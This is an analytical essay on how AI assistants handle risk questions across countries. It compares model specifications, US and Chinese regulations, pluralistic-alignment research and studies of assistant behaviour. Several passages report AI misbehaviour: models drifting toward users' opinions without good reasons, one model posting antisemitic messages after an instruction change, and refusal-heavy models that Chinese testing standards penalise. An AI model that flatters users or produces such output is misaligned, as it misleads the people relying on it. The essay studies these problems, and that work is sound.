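OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "respect social norms and applicable law" as an objective under the heading "Reflect well on OpenAI". The October 2026 version puts norms under a value called care. According to Newsroom America's summary, the model should consider the circumstances of the people its work affects and follow "relevant social and professional norms". These people include anyone who appears in the work or relies on it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). If the norms allow several reasonable approaches and the model has reason to think the user would want to compare them, it should briefly explain the important trade-offs.

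Suppose a midwife in Copenhagen asks for a leaflet about the hepatitis B vaccine. The leaflet should follow Danish policy, and one for a London clinic should follow the British schedule. This default determines the recommended action, but the estimate of how dangerous the virus is to an infected newborn stays the same in both leaflets.

It is less clear whether a country's prevailing opinion counts as a social norm. A norm is usually something people expect of each other, such as keeping a sick child away from school. A widespread belief that reactors are dangerous is not a norm in this sense, and if the model treated it as one, the default would conflict with objectivity. The more natural reading is that OpenAI wants its models to respect local practices without adopting local beliefs.

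When the model acts for a user, 日本時事新聞 reports, it needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This is close to an acceptable-risk threshold set by society's expectations. A farmer might have an agent schedule pesticide spraying, for example, and the drift that neighbours tolerate may differ between districts. Oddly, the permission comes from the farmer, although the neighbours bear the risk. Other rules in the Spec and the law would still limit what the farmer could authorise.

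### Whose threshold?

The October 2026 version also adds a default on supporting human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. On questions of risk, the user therefore sets the weighting and the threshold. If she wants to buy a cheap house beside a reactor and understands the risk estimate, the model may ask about the evacuation plan but should not decide for her that the risk is too high.

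In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether she means to make an exception, because ordering it at once would ignore her earlier request and flatly refusing would take that request too far.

Under OpenAI's rules on context, the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Advice that changes with the user's language, as Gemini's did in the headache experiment, would give them reason to wonder.

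Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. KIberblick describes an example that hardly anyone would dispute, in which a user has told the model she is pregnant and it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

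A harder example would set two of the values against each other. Suppose a parent wants a school newsletter about a measles outbreak in a village where most families refuse the MMR vaccine and consider any mention of it an insult. The parent's only instruction is that the newsletter should not offend anyone. Leaving the vaccine out would be more tactful, but including it would be more honest and safer for the children. OpenAI's principles suggest that the newsletter should mention the vaccine without scolding anyone, since people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". A worked example would have shown developers and users how firmly OpenAI holds to that.

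### What the public told OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries about how its models should behave. Participants ranked alternative answers to prompts on which people's values differ and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI turned their objections into proposals, adopting some and setting others aside. It declined to allow political content tailored to individual readers, which participants had been more willing to accept, because of the danger of large-scale targeted persuasion. In doing so, OpenAI put its own view of the risk above the participants'. That may well have been wise, since a campaign could use such content to send every voter a different argument about a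 proposed reactor. OpenAI also put off allowing erotica for adults, saying that it agreed in principle but needed more research.

The survey reveals little about national differences. A thousand people in 19 countries is an average of about 53 per country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and these online participants were not randomly sampled. OpenAI could use the survey to find rules that many people disliked, but not to learn whether Japanese and Brazilian users want different answers about nuclear power.

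### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document that "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's approach, which he sees as rules of action.

In the constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on opposite sides of political and moral divides. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, but to avoid false balance. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly even if the user does not want to hear it. OpenAI's 2024 flat-Earth example put much more emphasis on the user's right to her own beliefs.

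The safety of approved GM foods is a harder case than the shape of the Earth. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge when the evidence is clear enough to stop presenting both sides. Claude may also disagree with experts and official bodies when the evidence supports it. A model that followed this rule would have kept its old answer after the CDC changed its page on autism. The same freedom would be dangerous in a model that overestimated its ability to judge studies.

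Anthropic also asks Claude to be pluralistic, meaning that people of many traditions and worldviews should have reason to welcome its presence. That does not require pleasing everyone or endorsing a community's factual mistakes.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are more specific about health. Google tells the app to avoid medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus, under a wider rule against factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Of these developers, Google gives the plainest instruction to follow expert consensus, but the instruction covers only the risk estimate. Google does not explain what the app should do when two national health authorities disagree.

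xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in the instructions it published for its assistant Grok. In July 2025 they told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the second instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Instructions of this kind affect the risk estimate by changing which sources the model trusts. A rule against trusting the media's opinions could protect users from an alarmist report about a reactor, but it could also lead a model to discount an accurate one. Microsoft published its own rules in September 2026, Constantin reports.

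### American requirements

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

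Under guidance the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025, agencies must write both principles into their contracts and ask sellers for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the rules. The order lets sellers meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their instructions and specifications, so a published model spec is now useful for winning government business.

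The truth-seeking principle governs the risk estimate but does not specify who decides what is true. If the CDC bought a chatbot for its website, a truthful one would have to contradict the agency's page on autism. An official who wanted the chatbot to match the page could cite the wording on acknowledging uncertainty. The agency decides whether the seller has complied, and under the order, a seller that loses its contract for noncompliance must pay to remove the model.

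Neutrality is also hard to apply to risk weightings, because an assistant that ranks two technologies has to choose a weighting. Somebody would probably call that choice partisan in a comparison of nuclear power and wind, though few people would in a comparison of bridges.

Some American states have meanwhile restricted AI's role in health advice. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy. These laws cover recommendations and the authority behind them, but not what a model may say about the size of a risk.

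### Chinese requirements

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied to services for the public in mainland China since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that the law prohibits, such as incitement against the state or false and harmful information. They must also take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable.

In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical document on how providers should test their models, which led to a national standard in 2025. The provider keeps one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A second bank holds questions the model should answer, including some about health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. The second test discourages providers from making a model safe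 by having it refuse everything.

For medical information and other sensitive services, the same document lists as a risk any content seriously at odds with "scientific common sense or mainstream understanding". The phrase covers both expert consensus and local belief, which usually agree but differ on GM food in countries where most people think it unsafe. It gives no rule for choosing between them.

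Chinese health authorities have barred AI from replacing doctors in online consultations and from writing prescriptions automatically. These bans resemble the state laws in America, although the two countries' rules on political content have little in common.

| Text | What it governs in a risk judgment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Estimate (objectivity); action (norms); a threshold for harm to others when the model acts | Whether a widespread opinion is a social norm |
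| Anthropic's constitution | Estimate; contested weightings stay with the user | How clear the evidence must be before balance ends |
| Google's Gemini guidelines | Estimate, mainly on health | Which authority to follow when they conflict |
| xAI's instructions for Grok (July 2025) | Estimate, through the choice of sources | How to treat scientific bodies |
| US executive order | Estimate; limits on built-in weightings | Who decides what is true |
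| Chinese measures and standard | Estimate; political values that can affect a weighting | What to do if science and mainstream belief differ |
| California and Illinois laws | Action, and who may appear to recommend it | The size of the risk |

### Demands that one default cannot meet

Governments' rules do not conflict on most questions about these hazards. An assistant can give users in Washington and Beijing the same account of measles or of the death rate from coal and comply with both governments' rules.

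Refusals are different because no default can both answer a question and decline it. If a Chinese provider's question bank contains a political question that the model must refuse, a single worldwide model would refuse it in every country. OpenAI's 2025 position was that such a refusal is itself an agenda.

The two governments' rules on values also conflict, though less than they seem to. A developer that trains a model to uphold core socialist values has deliberately built in an ideological judgment. Disclosing this might satisfy part of the American order, which makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see. But disclosure would not meet the order's separate requirement that the model be a neutral, nonpartisan tool.

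Such rules could affect how an assistant estimates a physical risk. In August 2023 Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea. The International Atomic Energy Agency had concluded that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. China's government objected and banned Japanese seafood. Japanese officials speak of "treated water" and Chinese officials of "nuclear-contaminated water", so an assistant that uses either term takes a side. It could instead describe the water as filtered but still containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. But a user who asks whether the fish is safe still needs to know what the agency found. China's Interim Measures do not mention the subject, but a provider in Shanghai would have an obvious reason to give a vaguer answer than one in Osaka.

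Developers can handle most of these conflicts by running different versions in different countries, because the American order covers only what federal agencies buy and the Chinese measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. Separate versions are harder to maintain when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, as leading Chinese companies do. A clinic in Nairobi that runs such a model on its own computers may get refusals and emphases designed to satisfy a regulator in Beijing, even though no Kenyan law requires them.

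## Can one answer combine facts, local norms and the user's own values?

Running a different version of an assistant in each country does not help when two people in the same country need different answers. Researchers in AI, science advice and medicine have each proposed ways for an adviser to serve people who disagree.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic alignment* is research on making models reflect people's differing values instead of one average preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of it.

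An *Overton pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. This works well for the question of whether to build reactors, but badly for factual questions. Many people think GM food is unsafe, so the model would have to present that as a reasonable view. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly defined window can lead to false balance, and suggest that the model state how well supported each answer is. For factual questions, it would be safer to judge whether an answer is reasonable by the evidence alone.

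A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective. A user could ask it to assess a reactor as someone who cares most about future generations would. If she asks for "the Greek view" instead, she may get a stereotype, because Greeks disagree with each other.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A model that matched Spanish opinion would oppose nuclear power in nearly half of its answers, so the answer a user in Madrid got would depend on chance. Such a model is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but not for advising one person. Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose opinions a general model such as ChatGPT should match.

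A model can also match a country's average opinion while making large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swapped the groups' results would still match the overall 50%. Similarly, a model could attribute Australian men's views on nuclear power to women, and women's to men, and still get the national average about right.

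Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects and found none that met their criteria for testing whether a model can present the range of views within a country. So nobody seems to know how well an assistant could describe Kenyans' disagreements about GM maize.

### The honest broker

*Making sense of science in policy and politics*, by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., discusses what role a scientist should play in a political decision. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, while an *honest broker* clarifies the options and sometimes adds new ones. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website that lists possible destinations without recommending one. A *science arbiter* answers only questions that science can settle.

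Pielke warns mainly about the *stealth issue advocate*, who presents a political preference as science. An assistant can do this without anyone intending it, for example by telling a user that she has "no need to move" away from a reactor.

Pielke thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals do, because every individual has biases and gaps in knowledge. Asking several models is a poor substitute for a committee, since their default stances are so similar. An honest broker also has no stake in the outcome, according to *Devaluing Science*, which discusses Pielke's book in The New Atlantis. But some developers have a stake in nuclear power. Google, which makes Gemini, has agreed to buy electricity from new American reactors.

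Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, thought Pielke's scheme too simple. In *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), a review for American Scientist, she argued that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the options. Her example is a British committee whose 1984 report proposed allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, under state regulation, and banning it after that. This gave people with opposing moral views a rule that most could accept.

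Pielke agrees that the right role depends on the situation. People in the path of a tornado need to know when it will arrive, while people debating abortion law mostly disagree about values. A user with alarming symptoms is closer to the tornado case, and a list of every possible response could delay her.

### Shared decisions in medicine

Doctors have a more practical method for decisions that depend on a patient's values. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) divides the conversation into three steps. In "choice talk", the doctor explains that there is more than one reasonable option. In "option talk", she describes the benefits and harms of each. In "decision talk", she helps the patient work out what matters most to him and choose.

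Patients can begin this method without knowing what they want. Elwyn and colleagues describe a move from initial preferences to informed ones, which may take a patient time and conversations with his family.

There is good evidence that structured help of this kind works. A patient decision aid, such as a leaflet or a website, sets out the options and helps people clarify their values. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, the 2024 Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* combined 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. The aids raised people's knowledge scores by 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share who judged the risks accurately, with no sign that they increased anxiety or regret. But specialists usually write a decision aid for one choice, while an assistant has to improvise one for whatever the user asks.

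### The layered rule

Together, these proposals suggest a rule with three layers.

| Part of the answer | What decides it | What it varies with |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | The best evidence, including its uncertainty | Exposure and health, never local opinion |
| Possible actions | Local facts and law | The place where the person will face the risk |
| Weighting and threshold | The user's own values | The user, even among neighbours |

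World trade law similarly separates risk estimates from chosen levels of protection, but it lets the government choose the level. Under the layered rule, the assistant can report local opinion on a risk, but that opinion does not affect the estimate or replace the user's own view.

### Four questions

The next table compares the core of the answer under each simple policy. "Strict neutrality" here means taking no side on facts or values.

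| Question | Local norms | Expert consensus | Strict neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We moved from Copenhagen to Chicago with our two-year-old. Does she need the hepatitis B vaccine?" | "Yes, American children normally have it." | "Yes, the vaccine is safe and prevents a serious disease." | "Denmark and the United States have different policies." |
| "Is GM maize safe to eat?" | France: "Many people here avoid it." Kenya: "Many people here expect it to help." | "Yes, approved GM maize is as safe as other maize." | "Some people think so and others disagree." |
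| "Should we build new reactors?" | Germany: "No, we have given up nuclear power." France: "Yes, we plan to build more." | "They cause far fewer deaths than coal. Experts disagree about building more." | "There are arguments on both sides." |
| A Hindi speaker in San Francisco describes two weeks of headache, worsening vision and morning nausea. | If it guesses India: "See a doctor at a clinic." If it knows the city: "Go to the emergency room." | "A doctor should examine you today." | "Some doctors would send you to hospital and others would not." |

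For the parent, local norms and expert consensus agree. Under the layered rule, the assistant would also explain why the advice changed: "Few people in Denmark carry the virus, and clinics there test pregnant women, so she did not need the vaccine. Her risk in Chicago is also small, but at her age 30% to 50% of infections last for life. The vaccine is very safe and she can start it now. Her nursery may require it." The 90% figure for lifelong infection applies to babies infected around birth, so it would overstate the risk for a two-year-old.

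The president's schedule leaves out hepatitis B and the other two American schedules include it, so the assistant still has to choose which to mention first. The parent decides whether a small risk justifies the injections, but the order in which she hears about the schedules may influence her.

The assistant should first tell shoppers in both France and Kenya that approved GM maize is as safe to eat as other maize. It could then tell the French shopper that shops must label GM maize, so she can avoid it if she objects to seed patents, but that meat from animals that ate it needs no label. Kenya's government lifted a ban on GM imports in 2022, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended imports and planting while it considered a challenge. The assistant should therefore check the current position before telling a Kenyan shopper what she can buy. It should also warn her about mouldy maize,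 a much better-documented danger. In 2004, poison from mould on maize killed 125 people in Kenya.

Here the assistant has to judge how far the shared estimate applies. Many Kenyans eat maize every day, so a harm too small to notice in France could matter more in Kenya. Some evidence is reassuring. GM maize made up as much as a third of some rats' food in the two-year study by Steinberg and colleagues, and South Africans have eaten it as a staple for about two decades. But if a shopper asks about a daily diet, the assistant should still mention the lack of studies on people.

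Voters in Germany and France should get the same figures on the deaths, waste and cost associated with nuclear power. The assistant would tell the German voter that Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and the French voter that France's newest reactor, at Flamanville, began supplying electricity in 2024, 12 years late and at about four times the planned cost. It would then ask each voter what matters most to them and show which options best fit those priorities.

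The hardest choice is what to compare a new reactor with, because replacing coal would save many lives and replacing wind almost none. Flamanville took 17 years to build. If a German reactor begun in 2027 took as long, it would open in 2044, six years after the legal deadline for closing Germany's last coal plants. The comparison with coal would then be mostly irrelevant to a German voter deciding about new reactors, although it matters for judging the decision to close the old ones.

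In San Francisco, the best answer is short: "These symptoms can mean dangerous pressure inside your skull. A doctor needs to examine you today. Go to a hospital emergency room, which must examine you even if you cannot pay. You can ask for a Hindi interpreter." Unlike the model in the triage experiment, the assistant would use her language to infer what help she needs at the hospital, not where she lives.

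Asking about her attitude to risk before giving this advice would waste time, so the assistant has to set the threshold itself. A needless visit could take up her night and leave her with a large bill, but if a diagnosis is missed, she could lose her sight. If she then says the bill is too much for her, the assistant can help her find cheaper same-day care.

### Can a model keep the facts fixed?

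The layered rule requires a model to adapt its answers without changing the facts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this when giving advice on quitting smoking. The researchers wrote 12 introductions in which users stated their age and how much they knew. One user was a 16-year-old high school student, and another was a 40-year-old lung specialist who smoked. Six models answered four questions after each introduction, five times with an extra instruction and five times without it, for a total of 2,880 answers.

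The instruction required the models to give a minimum set of medical facts, a *factual floor*, to every user for whom those facts were relevant. The models could still vary their tone, vocabulary and examples.

Without the instruction, every model mentioned prescription medicines for quitting less often to teenagers, with gaps of 32 to 67 percentage points between age groups. Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to users who claimed expertise than to novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.2 of the seven kinds of fact the researchers counted, and gave claimed experts 2.7. A lung specialist probably knows the basics already, but someone who exaggerates their knowledge could miss something important.

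With the instruction, the age gaps shrank to 10 points or less in every model. But Grok 4.3 went from giving an average of 6.1 of the seven facts to 5.5, as its answers became less than half as long. It mentioned the health risks of smoking in 63% of answers, down from 83%. A developer who checked only whether the model treated users equally would have missed this loss.

The experiment also shows why giving everyone the same facts is not always the right goal. American guidance does not recommend these medicines for minors, so Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the minimum should depend on age. The automatic count could not distinguish answers that recommended a drug from answers that warned against it, and a teenager may need that warning.

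Guidance also varies by country. The instruction barred models from recommending nicotine patches or gum to pregnant women, in line with American guidance, but British clinics offer them to pregnant smokers. If a developer used the same instruction worldwide, a woman in Leeds might not hear about a treatment her own clinic offers. The minimum therefore needs to separate evidence about a treatment from a country's recommendation.

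### Values inside the estimate

A more basic objection is that the first layer is never purely factual. Inductive risk, the risk of harm from reaching a wrong conclusion, affects how much evidence researchers demand, and somebody has to decide which harms to count. Jasanoff similarly argues that collecting and organising information already involves values and should be open to democratic scrutiny. She would prefer experts to act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives and disclose the limits of what they know.

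An assistant can partly combine the three by checking whether a disputed assumption, such as Chernobyl's death toll, changes the answer, and giving the user both versions if it does. This does not help with uncounted harms. For example, deaths per unit of electricity leave out people who survive but lose their homes. If an assistant always starts with deaths, its users may come to think of safety only as avoiding deaths. Asking what worries the user before choosing the figures reduces this problem, but the developer still decides which figures the assistant gives users who have no particular worry.

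### Users who do not know their threshold

Few people can say what yearly risk of death they would accept from a nearby reactor, but most could say whether they would turn down a cheaper house because a reactor was nearby. An assistant can work from such choices and point out inconsistencies, such as when a user rejects the house near the reactor but is considering one on a flood plain.

Some users will still reply, "Just tell me what to do." Elwyn and colleagues warn that patients can feel abandoned when doctors leave the whole decision to them, and note that some patients come from cultures without a tradition of individuals making such decisions alone. Giving the user the final say is therefore a cultural choice too. If a user wants to follow her doctor's advice or decide with her family, the assistant should help her do that.

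When the user has no threshold and wants a recommendation, the assistant has to get one from elsewhere and may inadvertently use its own. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against her will. They asked each model ten times and also surveyed 25 doctors.

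The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. But in 82% of cases, a typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent where doctors were divided. The models often acknowledged values on both sides before choosing, so a balanced explanation doesn't guarantee that the recommendation will vary with the patient.

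Consistency is not a fault in itself. Each doctor answered only once and might well have repeated those answers if asked ten times. The researchers also forced a choice and did not let the models question the patient. However, a patient can ask another doctor, while Chandak and colleagues warn that a widely used model would apply its own priorities to a great many patients.

An assistant can reduce the danger by saying whose risk threshold it is using. It might say, "Your local health service advises the test at this level of risk, but some people in your position decline it." Local norms are then a starting point that the user can reject.

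### Matching or flattering?

An assistant might try to infer a user's threshold from her general attitude to risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested whether that attitude predicts which advice people prefer. In the study, 254 people each described two risky decisions from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. They then compared advice from a fairly bold model, Grok 4.20, with advice from a more cautious one, GPT-5.6 Terra. They also answered 30 survey questions about activities such as skydiving, and chose between lotteries and guaranteed payments.

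People who were bolder in the survey leaned more toward the bolder advice, but the relationship was weak. On a scale from −2 (strongly preferring the cautious model) to 2 (strongly preferring the bold one), each additional point on the seven-point survey raised the expected preference by 0.17. Survey scores explained only 1.7% of the variation in preferences. The average preference was −0.45, so even for someone with the highest score in the study, the expected preference was close to zero. Lottery choices did not predict preferences.

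An assistant would therefore learn very little from a personality test about what advice a user wants, let alone what advice would be good for her. Asking about the decision itself should work better, because a woman who goes rock climbing may still be very cautious about her daughter's vaccines.

Matching can also turn into flattery. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that an assistant that agreed with every user could appear pluralistic, because its answers would vary as much as its users' opinions do. Yet no user would meet an opposing view. Vishwarupe et al. want assistants to make disagreement visible and to change position only when given a reason. Their test was small and covered only two models, but both tended to move towards the user's view without giving good reasons.

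Fish and colleagues checked for flattery in 44,196 answers from 29 models. Users' survey scores had no detectable effect on how often the models recommended the riskier option, but the models' own scores did. A user's choice of model seemed to matter more than her attitude to risk. The lack of detectable flattery is only partly reassuring, because the models saw the dilemmas but not the users' survey scores, and the results don't rule out a modest effect. When users stated their identity outright in Törnberg and Schimmel's political experiment, the answers changed a great deal.

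Under the layered rule, the assistant may change its recommendation to suit the user's values, but not its estimate of the risk. Suppose the woman in San Francisco adds, "I'm not a worrier, so I can wait a week, can't I?" The assistant can accept that she dislikes hospitals, but it should describe the danger exactly as it would to a worrier.

### Risks to other people

The rule works best when the person choosing also bears the risk. Vaccination is different, because an infected child can infect others. In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. If 95% of the children at a school are immune and mix evenly, each case leads to 0.75 new ones on average (15 × 0.05), and an outbreak dies out. If immunity falls to 90%, each case leads to 1.5, and the outbreak grows.

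A parent who refuses the MMR vaccine because she accepts the risk of measles also accepts that risk for her child and her child's classmates. One of those classmates may be unable to get the vaccine because of cancer treatment. The parent's own tolerance for risk doesn't determine what she owes that classmate.

The assistant should therefore include harm to others in the risk estimate, even if the parent asks only about her own child. It should also tell her what the law and the school require. The layered rule leaves open how strongly the assistant should urge her to consider the classmates, because that is a value judgment. Someone who thinks parents have a duty to vaccinate will want more than one sentence about the classmates, while someone who puts parental freedom first may see even one sentence as pressure.

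Voting on reactors raises the same problem on a larger scale, because each voter helps choose a risk for people who voted the other way. The losers of an election at least had a say and have a chance to reverse the decision, while the neighbours have neither when a user consults an assistant. The assistant should therefore mention their interests as well as the user's.

### Asking where the user is

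To use local facts, the assistant needs to know where the user is, but finding out takes time and reveals something about her. A location and an illness may be enough to identify someone in a small town. The danger is greater where a government can demand records of conversations, or where the question concerns something illegal.

The four questions suggest that an assistant would seldom need to ask users where they live. The parent has already named both cities. The maize shopper can learn that approved GM maize is safe to eat without saying where she lives. She needs to name her country only if she wants to know about labels or what is on sale. A voter who asks about "my country" could get the general figures first and then decide whether to name it.

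The assistant usually needs to know only the user's country, though for school vaccines in the United States it also needs the state. If the user would rather not say, the assistant can give answers for two or three likely places or name the local rule to look up. In an emergency, it should give the urgent advice before asking anything. The woman with the headache needs to see a doctor today whether she is in San Francisco or Mumbai, and her location affects only where she should go.
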